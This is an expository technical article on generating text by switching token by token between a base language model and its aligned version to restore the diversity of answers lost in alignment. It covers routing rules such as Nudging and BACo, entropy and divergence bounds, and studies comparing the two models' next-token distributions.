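# Switching Between Base and Aligned Language Models Token by Token to Restore Output Diversity

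## Base models, aligned models and the loss of variety

Base-aligned switching generates text by alternating between two language models within one document. One is a base model, trained only to predict text. The other is an aligned model, which is the same network or a similar one after further training on instructions, human preferences or both. A rule decides which model writes each token or word. The aligned model usually gives better answers, but its answers to the same open-ended question tend to be far more alike than the base model's. Researchers are testing whether letting the base model write part of the text can restore some of that variety without lowering quality.

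### From probabilities to text

Language models read and write tokens, short units such as a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Given a prompt and the text generated so far, a model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Because each step depends on all the earlier ones, a single early draw can determine how the answer turns out.

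Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt gets only one answer. Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities before the draw. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) defines this adjustment as raising each probability to the power 1/T, then dividing by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 changes nothing, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and very large values make all tokens almost equally likely. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p, commonly 0.9.

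Two numbers describe how certain a model is at a given position. Top-1 probability is the probability of the most likely token. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures the spread of the whole distribution, and its exponential is the effective number of choices, which is exactly 4 for four equally likely tokens. Suppose a model has written "This summer, go to" and only four continuations are possible. With invented figures, the two kinds of model might look like this:

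| Next word | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Maine | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Chicago | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Hawaii | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **Top-1 probability** | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| **Entropy** | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| **Effective number of choices** | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps all four places for the base model but only Yellowstone for the aligned model, so every sample from the aligned model names Yellowstone.

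### What alignment training does

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or the rest of a forum page. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with good responses. In preference training, they then use human judgements of which response is better, either to train a separate reward model that scores answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or to train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

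Both the data and the objective used in alignment push models towards similar answers. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) note in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that developers combine many annotators' preferences into one signal, and training moves the model towards what annotators like on average. The objective rewards answers individually and has no term for variety, so the reward is highest when the model puts all probability on the single best-scoring answer, as Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which limits this collapse and in principle preserves some of the base model's variety.

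### Variety across answers

Researchers in this field measure diversity across a group of answers, which they collect by sending a model the same prompt several times independently. Lexical diversity is variation in wording, and semantic diversity is variation in meaning or ideas.

Responses can easily differ in wording but give the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts with many valid answers, shows five responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a question about the best car to get in 2023. The responses are worded differently, but all five name the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars.

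To count ideas automatically, Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this test and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, which then sorts groups of answers into clusters by meaning. The classifier is usable but quite noisy. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 held-out pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix.

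The usual alternative is to represent each text as a vector, called an embedding, and compute the cosine similarity between vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people's nearly identical ideas about eating more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. This measure can therefore exaggerate the gap in variety between people and models.

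### How large the loss is

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the switching scheme BACo, reports a pilot on Meta's Llama-3-8B and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew ten answers per prompt from each model. Grouped by meaning, the base model's ten answers fell into 8.13 clusters on average and the aligned model's into 2.58. A reward model gave the base answers an average score of 1.28 and the aligned answers 7.62. The base model's answers thus formed about three times as many clusters but were plainly much worse. The ratio of rewards is harder to interpret than the ratio of cluster counts because a reward scale has no natural zero.

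That low score also casts some doubt on the 8.13, because a rambling or broken answer can form its own cluster just as a good idea can. Shypula and colleagues tested how much this matters with 108 open-ended programming tasks. They counted a program as valid only if it ran without error and returned a value on every test input, and treated two valid programs as the same if their outputs matched on all of those inputs. When invalid programs earned no credit, models with preference training showed more semantic diversity than base models or models with instruction tuning alone, because many more of their programs worked. Among valid programs only, the preference-trained models were less diverse. Alignment therefore reduces variety among good answers, but a base model on its own is a poor source of that variety.

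Models other than the small Llama model also give similar answers repeatedly. On *NoveltyBench*, with ten samples per prompt at T = 1, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models gave more, with 6.74 for Llama-3.2-1B, and larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones. The human comparison group was eight of the benchmark's own authors, all at one university. They were probably less varied than the public, but their answers still varied more than those of most of the models.

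Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same thing with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' answers to requests for metaphors had an average similarity of 0.805. They dispute what these scores mean, because answers to one prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled metaphors by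 content, without embeddings, and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers about time. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers, and people may also favour the river.

These surveys cover finished assistants and show that aligned models repeat themselves. The evidence that alignment is the cause comes from comparing base models with their aligned versions, as in the Llama-3 pilot.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

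Raising the aligned model's temperature can make other suitable answers more likely, but it also raises the probability of unsuitable tokens. Suppose a thousandth of the probability in the table above moves from Yellowstone to 100,000 unsuitable tokens, spread evenly among them. At T = 1.5 the three other destinations rise from 3% to about 9% together, but the unsuitable tokens rise from 0.1% to 29%. At T = 2 the unsuitable tokens hold 89% and the three destinations fall back below 3%. Real distributions do not have such an even tail, so these figures exaggerate the damage, but the mechanism is the same. Nucleus sampling offers limited protection. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) notes that high temperature can flatten the distribution so much that very unlikely tokens enter the nucleus.

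The same temperature setting also applies both to the choice of destination, where several words would work, and to the second half of a place name, where only one would. The software draws each answer independently, so nothing steers the second answer away from the first. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* makes this point about sampling in general.

At moderate settings, changing the decoding rule can have little effect on an aligned model. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) attribute this to alignment leaving few plausible next tokens to choose from. They compared T = 0.6 with a nucleus of 0.9 against T = 1.0 with no truncation on science and mathematics questions. At the looser setting, the base model Llama-3-70B lost 18.6% of its accuracy and the aligned version lost 3.3%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the losses were 31.5% and 19.8%,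 so the smaller aligned model was much more sensitive to the setting than the larger one.

Raising the sampling temperature degrades a model's output before it adds many new ideas. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-Chat write stories from one fixed prompt at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which had models rate emotions across cultures, reports incoherent output from most models at T = 2.0. At the highest workable temperatures, the effective number of response categories changed by less than 0.5 for most models. The loss of accuracy at higher temperatures varies a great deal by model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of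 thirteen open-weight models lost 17 to 38 accuracy points on the MMLU-Pro question set between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10.

Jiang and colleagues tried a more selective sampler, min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction (here a tenth) of the top token's. Even at T = 2.0, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no one has shown that min-p raises diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other decoding methods. Deng and colleagues provide more informative evidence on plain temperature. They measured ideas by meaning and found that a higher temperature did not close the gap between GPT-4o and people.

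Matching the overall randomness of real text does not put that randomness in the right places either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo, an open model family, matches the entropy of the training data at a temperature of about 1.9. But the resulting text strayed further from plausible continuations than the real data did, and an independent model gave it a lower likelihood. Some users cannot change the sampling settings at all. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

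Prompting works better. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human writers. Evidently, the models could still produce varied answers after alignment. However, this method must generate the answers one after another, and the distribution of first answers stays as narrow as before.

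### Handing a token to another model

Switching leaves the aligned model's distribution unchanged but changes which model generates each part of the text. A handoff is a switch, partway through a text, to a different model for the next token or word. A router, which can be a fixed rule or a trained component, determines when handoffs happen. In many schemes it compares a signal, such as top-1 probability, with a threshold γ. Moving the threshold changes each model's share of the text. After a handoff, the receiving model takes all the text so far as input, including the other model's words, and continues from there. In the travel example, the aligned model could write the polite opening, the base model could supply the destination, and the aligned model could then describe Maine as competently as it would have described Yellowstone.

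The example assumes that the narrowing happened at one word. It may instead run through the whole answer, including its structure, tone and order of points, in which case borrowing a few words would mostly change the phrasing. It is also unclear which words the other model should write. Two of the best-known schemes use the base model's uncertainty in opposite ways. Where the base model is uncertain, Nudging uses the aligned model, while BACo's uncertainty rule uses the base model. Both choices depend on whether the lost diversity is concentrated in a few tokens that another model could write, which is an empirical question.

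## What switching between two models can restore in theory

Probability theory alone settles part of what switching can restore, whichever two models a scheme combines.

### The switch as a mixed policy

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, write a handoff as a mixed policy. A policy here is a rule that assigns a next-token distribution to every possible text so far. One model, the primary, writes by default, and the other, the intervention model, writes at selected positions. At step t, a switching variable S_t takes the value 0 or 1 depending on the text so far. The software then draws the next token from

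π_mix = (1 − S_t) × π_prim + S_t × π_int

where π_prim and π_int are the two models' next-token distributions. S_t is never a fraction, so each token comes from one model's own distribution, and the other model affects it only through the earlier text. Wang and colleagues define BACo by an equation of the same form.

In practice, Nudging and BACo switch only between words, because two models may split the same word into different tokens. BACo also has the aligned model write the first token of every answer. Some of BACo's rules sample a candidate word from each model and check what kind of word it is, so under these rules S_t depends partly on chance.

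### Averaging and speculative decoding

In an invented example, a travel question has eight possible destinations. The base model gives each a probability of 1/8. The aligned model gives Yellowstone 0.93 and the other seven 0.01 each. A destination with probability p appears at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. Adding this up over the eight destinations gives the expected number of distinct destinations, which is 5.9 for the base model and 1.7 for the aligned model.

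Switching to the base model at this word yields the full 5.9. An equal average of the two distributions gives Yellowstone 0.53 and each other place 0.07, which yields about 4.5. But averaging normally applies at every word, including those where the base model adds nothing useful. Suppose that at each word of a 200-word answer, the base model gives 1% of its probability to words that would spoil the text, and the aligned model gives them none. Under equal averaging, 63% of answers would contain at least one such word. If the base model wrote only ten of the 200 words, about 10% would. The real advantage of switching is probably smaller, since a base model's mistakes are likely to cluster at the uncertain words that a router might hand to it.

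Drawing a token from an equal average of the two models' next-token probabilities gives the same result as tossing a coin to choose a model and drawing from that model. Averaging is therefore a switch that ignores the text. BACo's random router, a baseline that picks the base model with a fixed probability, amounts to averaging at each token, so another router can outperform it only by choosing the right positions for each model. However, if each model is certain of a different word, averaging produces each word half the time, whereas a text-based switch produces the same word every time.

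*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compares its scheme with two other ways to combine distributions. One averages over each model's top five tokens. The other, proxy tuning, uses the difference between a small base model and its aligned version to rescale a larger base model's probabilities.

Speculative decoding also interleaves two models, but it exactly preserves the larger model's distribution. To generate text faster, a small model drafts several tokens and the larger model checks them all in one pass. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) gives the procedure. If the drafting model assigns a token probability q and the checking model assigns it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q. Accepted drafts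 contribute min(p, q) to each token's final probability and replacements contribute max(0, p − q), so the total is always p.

Suppose the base model drafts the destination and the aligned model checks it. The base model proposes Maine one time in eight, and the software accepts 8% of those proposals, so Maine ends up with a probability of 0.01. The software replaces every rejected proposal with Yellowstone, which ends up with a probability of 0.93. Ten samples still contain 1.7 different destinations on average, the same as with the aligned model alone.

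The procedure can still be useful for switching. Narasimhan and colleagues show that it can preserve the output distribution of a mixed policy instead of a single model. It then checks each draft against whichever distribution the switching rule selects, so a switching scheme can run faster without changing what it generates.

### Entropy in meaning and in phrasing

The entropy of the whole text, Y, measures how much randomness a switch restores. By the chain rule, which Yang and colleagues use in defining their branching factor, total entropy is the sum of the expected entropies of the separate steps:

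H(Y) = Σ E[H(X_t | X_<t)]

X_t is the token at step t, X_<t is the text before it, and E is an average over the texts that the process produces. Under a mixed policy with a text-based switch, each term is the entropy of the next-token distribution of whichever model is used at that step. A handoff to the base model can raise the total entropy directly by replacing a narrow distribution with a wide one. It can also raise or lower the later terms, because the later tokens follow different text.

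*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes an earlier method that combines base and instruction-tuned models as limited by the base model's diversity. For a text-based hard switch, this is true at any single step where the base model has the wider distribution, but it need not be true for a whole text. Suppose a base model starts the same quiz 99% of the time and otherwise writes "Visit" followed by one of eight equally likely destinations. Its total entropy is 0.08 nats. If an aligned model always writes "Visit" and the base model then supplies the destination, the total is 2.08 nats. Every token must still come from one of two fixed models, even when a trained router chooses between them.

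A rise in total entropy may consist entirely of new wording. Let C be the meaning of Y, or more exactly the cluster that Y belongs to when someone groups texts by meaning. A text determines its own cluster, so the total splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y | C)

H(C) is the entropy over meanings, and H(Y | C) is the entropy that remains once the meaning is known, which comes from variation in phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, call H(C) semantic entropy and illustrate it with a question about the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over them is 0.33. About two thirds of the total entropy therefore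 comes from phrasing.

Wording probably accounts for a larger share of the entropy in long answers, because each word that the model could have phrased differently adds to the total. If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.5 nats, the total is 100 nats, and a choice among eight equally likely destinations accounts for only 2.08 of them, or about 2%. A switching scheme could therefore recover most of a base model's entropy and still recommend the same destination, such as Yellowstone, every time.

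The same ambiguity affects the signals that routers use. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that uncertainty over tokens mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. According to *Intent Factored Generation*, raising the temperature increases variation in both, but mostly in phrasing. Its method generates a short statement of intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, and then writes the response from it at a lower one. Most of the randomness thus goes into the statement of intent, where a single changed token can alter the whole answer. A router needs to achieve a similar effect by choosing the positions at which it switches models.

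The size of each part depends on what counts as the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers if each implies the other in the context of the question. Their automatic classifier was 92.7% and 95.5% accurate against hand labels on two question-answering datasets. This strict test suits short factual answers, but two travel recommendations of several paragraphs will rarely imply each other in full, so nearly every text would form its own cluster and almost all the entropy would count as meaning. For longer responses, *Intent Factored Generation* has a language model judge whether two texts are similar, and places any chain of similar pairs in one cluster. This test is looser, but it can group texts that have little in common if a chain of similar pairs connects them.

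### Opposite rules for the same uncertainty

Nudging and BACo-P, BACo's basic uncertainty rule, both choose a model by comparing the base model's top-1 probability with a threshold γ. Given the same preceding text and the same γ, they always choose opposite models. When the probability is below γ, Nudging uses the aligned model and BACo-P uses the base model. Raising γ therefore makes Nudging use the aligned model more often and BACo-P use it less often.

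Fei and colleagues treat uncertainty as a sign of disagreement, because a base model tends to be unsure where an aligned model would write something different. They want to improve the base model's answers, so it makes sense to use the aligned model at those points. Wang and colleagues instead take a low top-1 probability to mean that several continuations are plausible, which makes the position a natural place to add variety. A top-1 probability below 0.4 guarantees more than 2.5 effective choices, although some may be bad. Both interpretations can be correct for the same word, since the aligned model may disagree with the base model where several continuations are plausible.

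Nudging's rule has the same form as a standard rule for model cascades, where a small model writes by default and a stronger model takes over when the small model's confidence is low. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that this rule can be poor, because the small model's confidence does not show which model would better predict the next token. The best rule for a single step switches to the stronger model when its expected loss is lower by more than a set penalty for using it. This loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of real text, but does not measure variety across samples.

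The losses are unknown during generation, so a practical version compares the two models' top-1 probabilities. Its accuracy depends on how well those probabilities reflect the chance of being right. For the travel question, it would choose the aligned model, whose top-1 probability is 0.93, over the base model, whose top-1 probability is 0.125, even if all eight places were equally good suggestions. BACo-P reverses the usual cascade rule, which makes sense only if variety is one of the goals.

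### A two-word example

The invented travel answer now also has an opening word. The base model chooses each of five openings with probability 0.2, and the aligned model always writes "Sure". The destination probabilities are the same as before and, for now, do not depend on the opening. The opening changes only how the answer is phrased, so its entropy measures variety in phrasing, while the destination's entropy measures variety in meaning.

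With a threshold of 0.4, which Fei and colleagues used for Llama-2, the base model counts as uncertain at both words. The table leaves out BACo's special treatment of the first token to show the uncertainty rule by itself.

| Rule | Opening written by | Destination written by | Phrasing entropy | Meaning entropy | Total entropy | Distinct destinations in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
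| Aligned writes when base is uncertain (Nudging) | Aligned | Aligned | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Base writes when base is uncertain (BACo-P) | Base | Base | 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.69 | 5.9 |
| Aligned writes style, base writes uncertain content | Aligned | Base | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 5.9 |
| Base writes style, aligned writes content | Base | Aligned | 1.61 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 1.7 |

Nudging's rule reproduces the aligned model here. BACo-P reproduces the base model, along with any harm that a poor opening does to the rest of the answer. To combine the aligned opening with the base model's range of destinations, a rule has to classify the opening as style. Total entropy would be a misleading measure of success. It is almost the same whether the base model writes only the destination (2.08) or only the opening (2.00), but the number of destinations is 5.9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

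Lowering BACo-P's threshold to 0.15 would give the opening to the aligned model and the destination to the base model, because the base model's top-1 probability is 0.2 at the opening and 0.125 at the destination. Uncertainty alone cannot distinguish an opening from a destination, so this works only because the example has more destinations than openings. With eight openings and five destinations, the same threshold would reverse the assignments.

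BACo therefore has further rules that give the aligned model punctuation and formatting, or function words such as "and" and "if". These categories only approximate style. For instance, "Sure" is not punctuation. The first-token rule would assign it to the aligned model, but that rule doesn't cover stylistic words later in an answer.

The example so far assumes that the opening leaves the destination probabilities unchanged. In practice, an assistant-like opening can make a base model continue more like an assistant, with less varied output. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of narrowing. Suppose that after "Sure" the base model gives Yellowstone a probability of 0.65 and the other seven places 0.05 each. Ten samples would then contain about 3.8 different destinations, fewer than the 5.9 with unchanged probabilities but more than twice the aligned model's 1.7.

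At a threshold of 0.4, the base model no longer counts as uncertain about the destination. After an aligned opening, BACo-P now leaves the destination to the aligned model and gets only 1.7. Adding a style check makes no difference, because the destination still fails the uncertainty test. Nudging's rule lets the base model write the destination and gets 3.8, so it now produces more variety than BACo-P, even though it was designed for quality and BACo-P for diversity. Raising BACo-P's threshold above 0.65 would let the base model write the destination again, but it would also give the base model every other word for which its top-1 probability is below the new threshold, including words where variety only does harm.

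### Bounds on the mixed policy

For rules that respond to disagreement between the models instead of uncertainty in one of them, *Sparse but Critical* derives a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the mixed policy and the intervention model. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of ln(P/Q) over texts sampled from P, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

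Like entropy, the divergence between two text generators is a sum over steps. Suppose the intervention model writes whenever the KL divergence from the primary model's next-token distribution to its own exceeds a threshold ε. At those steps the mixed policy matches the intervention model exactly and adds nothing to the sum. Each remaining step adds at most ε. For the whole text, therefore,

KL(P_mix ‖ P_int) ≤ ε × E[N_0]

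where P_mix and P_int are the distributions over complete texts and N_0 is the number of steps that the primary model writes.

The bound weakens as texts get longer. With ε = 0.01 and 480 steps by the primary model, it is 4.8. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is 0.02, the chance that a text has any given property, such as recommending Maine, differs by at most 0.1 between the two processes. At 4.8, the inequality places no limit on the difference. The exact divergence is the average divergence at the primary model's steps multiplied by the expected number of those steps. *Sparse but Critical* notes that this average is typically far below ε when the two models are already close. The strength of the guarantee in practice depends on this average, which has to be measured.

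The paper's experiments used a different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. A similar bound exists for it, but only if the rule weights the two models by how likely each process was to produce the text so far. The experiments weighted them equally, so the bound does not strictly apply. Even with the correct weighting, the experiments' thresholds of 0.002 to 0.1 would push the bound past 0.69 after about 7 to 350 steps by the primary model, and beyond that point the bound holds for any two models.

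Neither bound applies to Nudging or BACo-P. A base model can be confident and still disagree sharply with the aligned model, so an uncertainty threshold does not limit the divergence at steps where it doesn't trigger a switch. A disagreement rule would avoid one of the failures in the travel example. With the aligned model as primary and ε = 0.1, the base model would still generate the destination after "Sure", where the divergence is 0.22. But it would also generate the opening, where the divergence is 1.61.

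When the bound is tight, it also limits how much diversity switching on disagreement can restore. Grouping texts by meaning cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so a mixed policy that is close to one model in its texts is at least as close to it in its meanings. A policy that always uses the aligned model's token where the two models disagree therefore keeps that model's narrow range of ideas along with its quality, while one that always uses the base model's token keeps the base model's faults along with its variety. Combining the aligned model's quality with the base model's variety requires using each model at some of the disagreements.

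## Token-by-token comparisons of base and aligned models

Switching between two models can only change a text at positions where their predictions differ. To measure how common these positions are, researchers take a finished text, give both models the same preceding tokens at each position, and compare their next-token distributions. An influential 2023 comparison found that base and aligned models agree at most positions, and Nudging builds on that result.

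### Ranking the aligned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer each query by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and checked where the aligned model's next token ranked by probability under the base model. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

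The comparison used 1,000 instructions from nine datasets. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. In the other two pairs, Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct, the aligned model had only instruction tuning. The paper reports that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs, although the 92.2% figure would leave 7.8% for the Llama-2 chat pair.

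Mostly the same tokens shifted in all three pairs, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), and others start a list ("Here", "including", "1"). Others appear in refusals and warnings ("sorry", "apolog", "must point"), and "Remember" introduces a closing reminder. Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the name "Chihuahua" and details of its weight and length appeared at unshifted positions.

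The two models' predictions also became more alike as the answer went on. The KL divergence between their distributions fell, and the probability that the base model gave to the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. After about the fifth token, the average base rank was below 5. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment matters most for early tokens. Some of the decline in divergence may occur because more preceding text makes the next word easier for any model to predict.

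### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, another 2023 study, in which instruction tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a good assistant. Lin and colleagues regard that result as indirect evidence because it shows how little training is enough but not what the training changes.

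They also tested the hypothesis without any training. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model a system prompt and three fixed example answers in an assistant's style. Each example affirms the question, explains its points in detail and ends with a summary and a safety note. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their aligned versions on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. If a prompt can produce most of the improvement, the base model must already have the knowledge.

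The hypothesis is about where knowledge comes from. Restoring diversity by switching models at a few words also assumes that the variety lost in alignment is lost at those words. Neither the rank counts nor URIAL tested this assumption, because both concern the quality or content of single answers.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

To compare the models directly, a router must run both at every position. Fei and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive signal in the base model alone. They used the ranking method to compare Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions, on 200 samples each from a mathematics set (GSM8K), a general knowledge set (MMLU) and Lin and colleagues' open-ended instructions. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's token ranked below third in the base model's distribution, the same test used for shifted positions.

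The base and aligned models disagreed more often when the base model was less certain. For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, their top tokens differed more than 90% of the time where the base model's top-1 probability was below 0.1. Positions where this probability was below 0.5 included over 80% of the alignment-related positions but made up only 11% of all positions.

Many of the flagged positions are probably not alignment-related. If 5% to 7% of positions are shifted, as in the 7B pairs, then between about a third and two thirds of the flagged positions would be shifted. At the rest, the base model is uncertain, but the aligned model still picks one of the base model's top three tokens. Nudging uses the aligned model at these positions too. They may matter more for diversity than the shifted positions, because the base model has several options there and the aligned model may consistently pick the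 same one.

The 90% figure is also weaker evidence about alignment than it seems. Fei and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that base models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. If a calibrated model's top-1 probability is below 0.1, its first choice for the next word will be wrong more than 90% of the time in any text, including one written by a person. So when the base model's confidence is low, a text will probably depart from its first choice whether or not alignment is the reason.

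At alignment-related positions, aligned models of different sizes often rank similar tokens highly. In the Llama-2 and Gemma-2 families, the large aligned model's top token was among the smallest aligned model's top three at 58% to 88% of these positions, depending on the task. In the OLMo family, the share was only 38% to 47%. Because of this similarity, a small aligned model can substitute for a large one, but swapping aligned models within a family may add little variety at these positions.

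### Divergence after reinforcement learning

Newer work compares whole distributions instead of ranks. *Sparse but Critical* used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether a checkable answer is correct rather than on human preferences. One version used SimpleRL, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The other used DAPO, which removes the penalty for moving away from that point and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

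The trained models each wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. But in individual answers, high divergence appeared sporadically throughout.

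When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on the same base model, far more positions had high divergence, and the average divergence stayed elevated across the whole answer. Training after pretraining therefore doesn't always change only a few positions. Most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning, so the figures of 83% and 98% are a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant differs from its base model.

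Base-model uncertainty does not always predict where the base and trained models diverge. After SimpleRL and after supervised fine-tuning, high divergence occurred mainly where the base model had high entropy, so an uncertainty threshold would find many of the changes. DAPO also changed tokens the base model was confident about, which a threshold would miss. A comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traced this behaviour to the setting that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. With a stricter setting, more of the changes occurred where the base model was uncertain.

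Most positions where the base and aligned models diverged little had low entropy, but a noticeable share had high entropy. At these high-entropy positions, the aligned model is still about as varied as the base model, so letting the base model choose the token would not restore any diversity.

High divergence between the base and aligned models was common at function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations, and rare at numerals and operators. Yet "the", one of the most frequent high-divergence tokens, had low divergence in most of its appearances. Whether the models differ at a word depends on its place in the argument, so a list of words would not find the changed positions. This is a problem for routers that sort words by type.

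### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Some recent evidence favours the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least in the broad sense that later training selects from what the base model can already do. In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning usually promoted a token that was already plausible under the base model, even where it changed the distribution most. At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

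The narrower claim that the changes are mostly stylistic is harder to defend. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis on models they had trained on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

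| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, words such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid" stood out among the shifted tokens, and the researchers attribute many of them to the surface style of the training data. After GRPO, the shifted tokens were more often words such as "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined", which the researchers describe as not merely stylistic. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it rests on word clouds, and a word like "sum" can mark either a new step in a calculation or a rephrasing of an old one. The starting models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, had also been trained as assistants or reasoners already, so the percentages show what further training adds, not the full difference from a base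 model.

The same ranking method gives small percentages even when training is meant to add knowledge. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining language models on medical text, updating only some newly added layers. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose by about 2 to 3 points for all four models tested. Only 2.18% of tokens shifted, including "diagnosis", "symptoms", "diabetes" and "prescription". Updating all the parameters on the same kind of text shifted 5.61%, which is within Lin and colleagues' range for alignment. Training on medical facts can therefore shift about 5% of tokens, as can training in an assistant's style.

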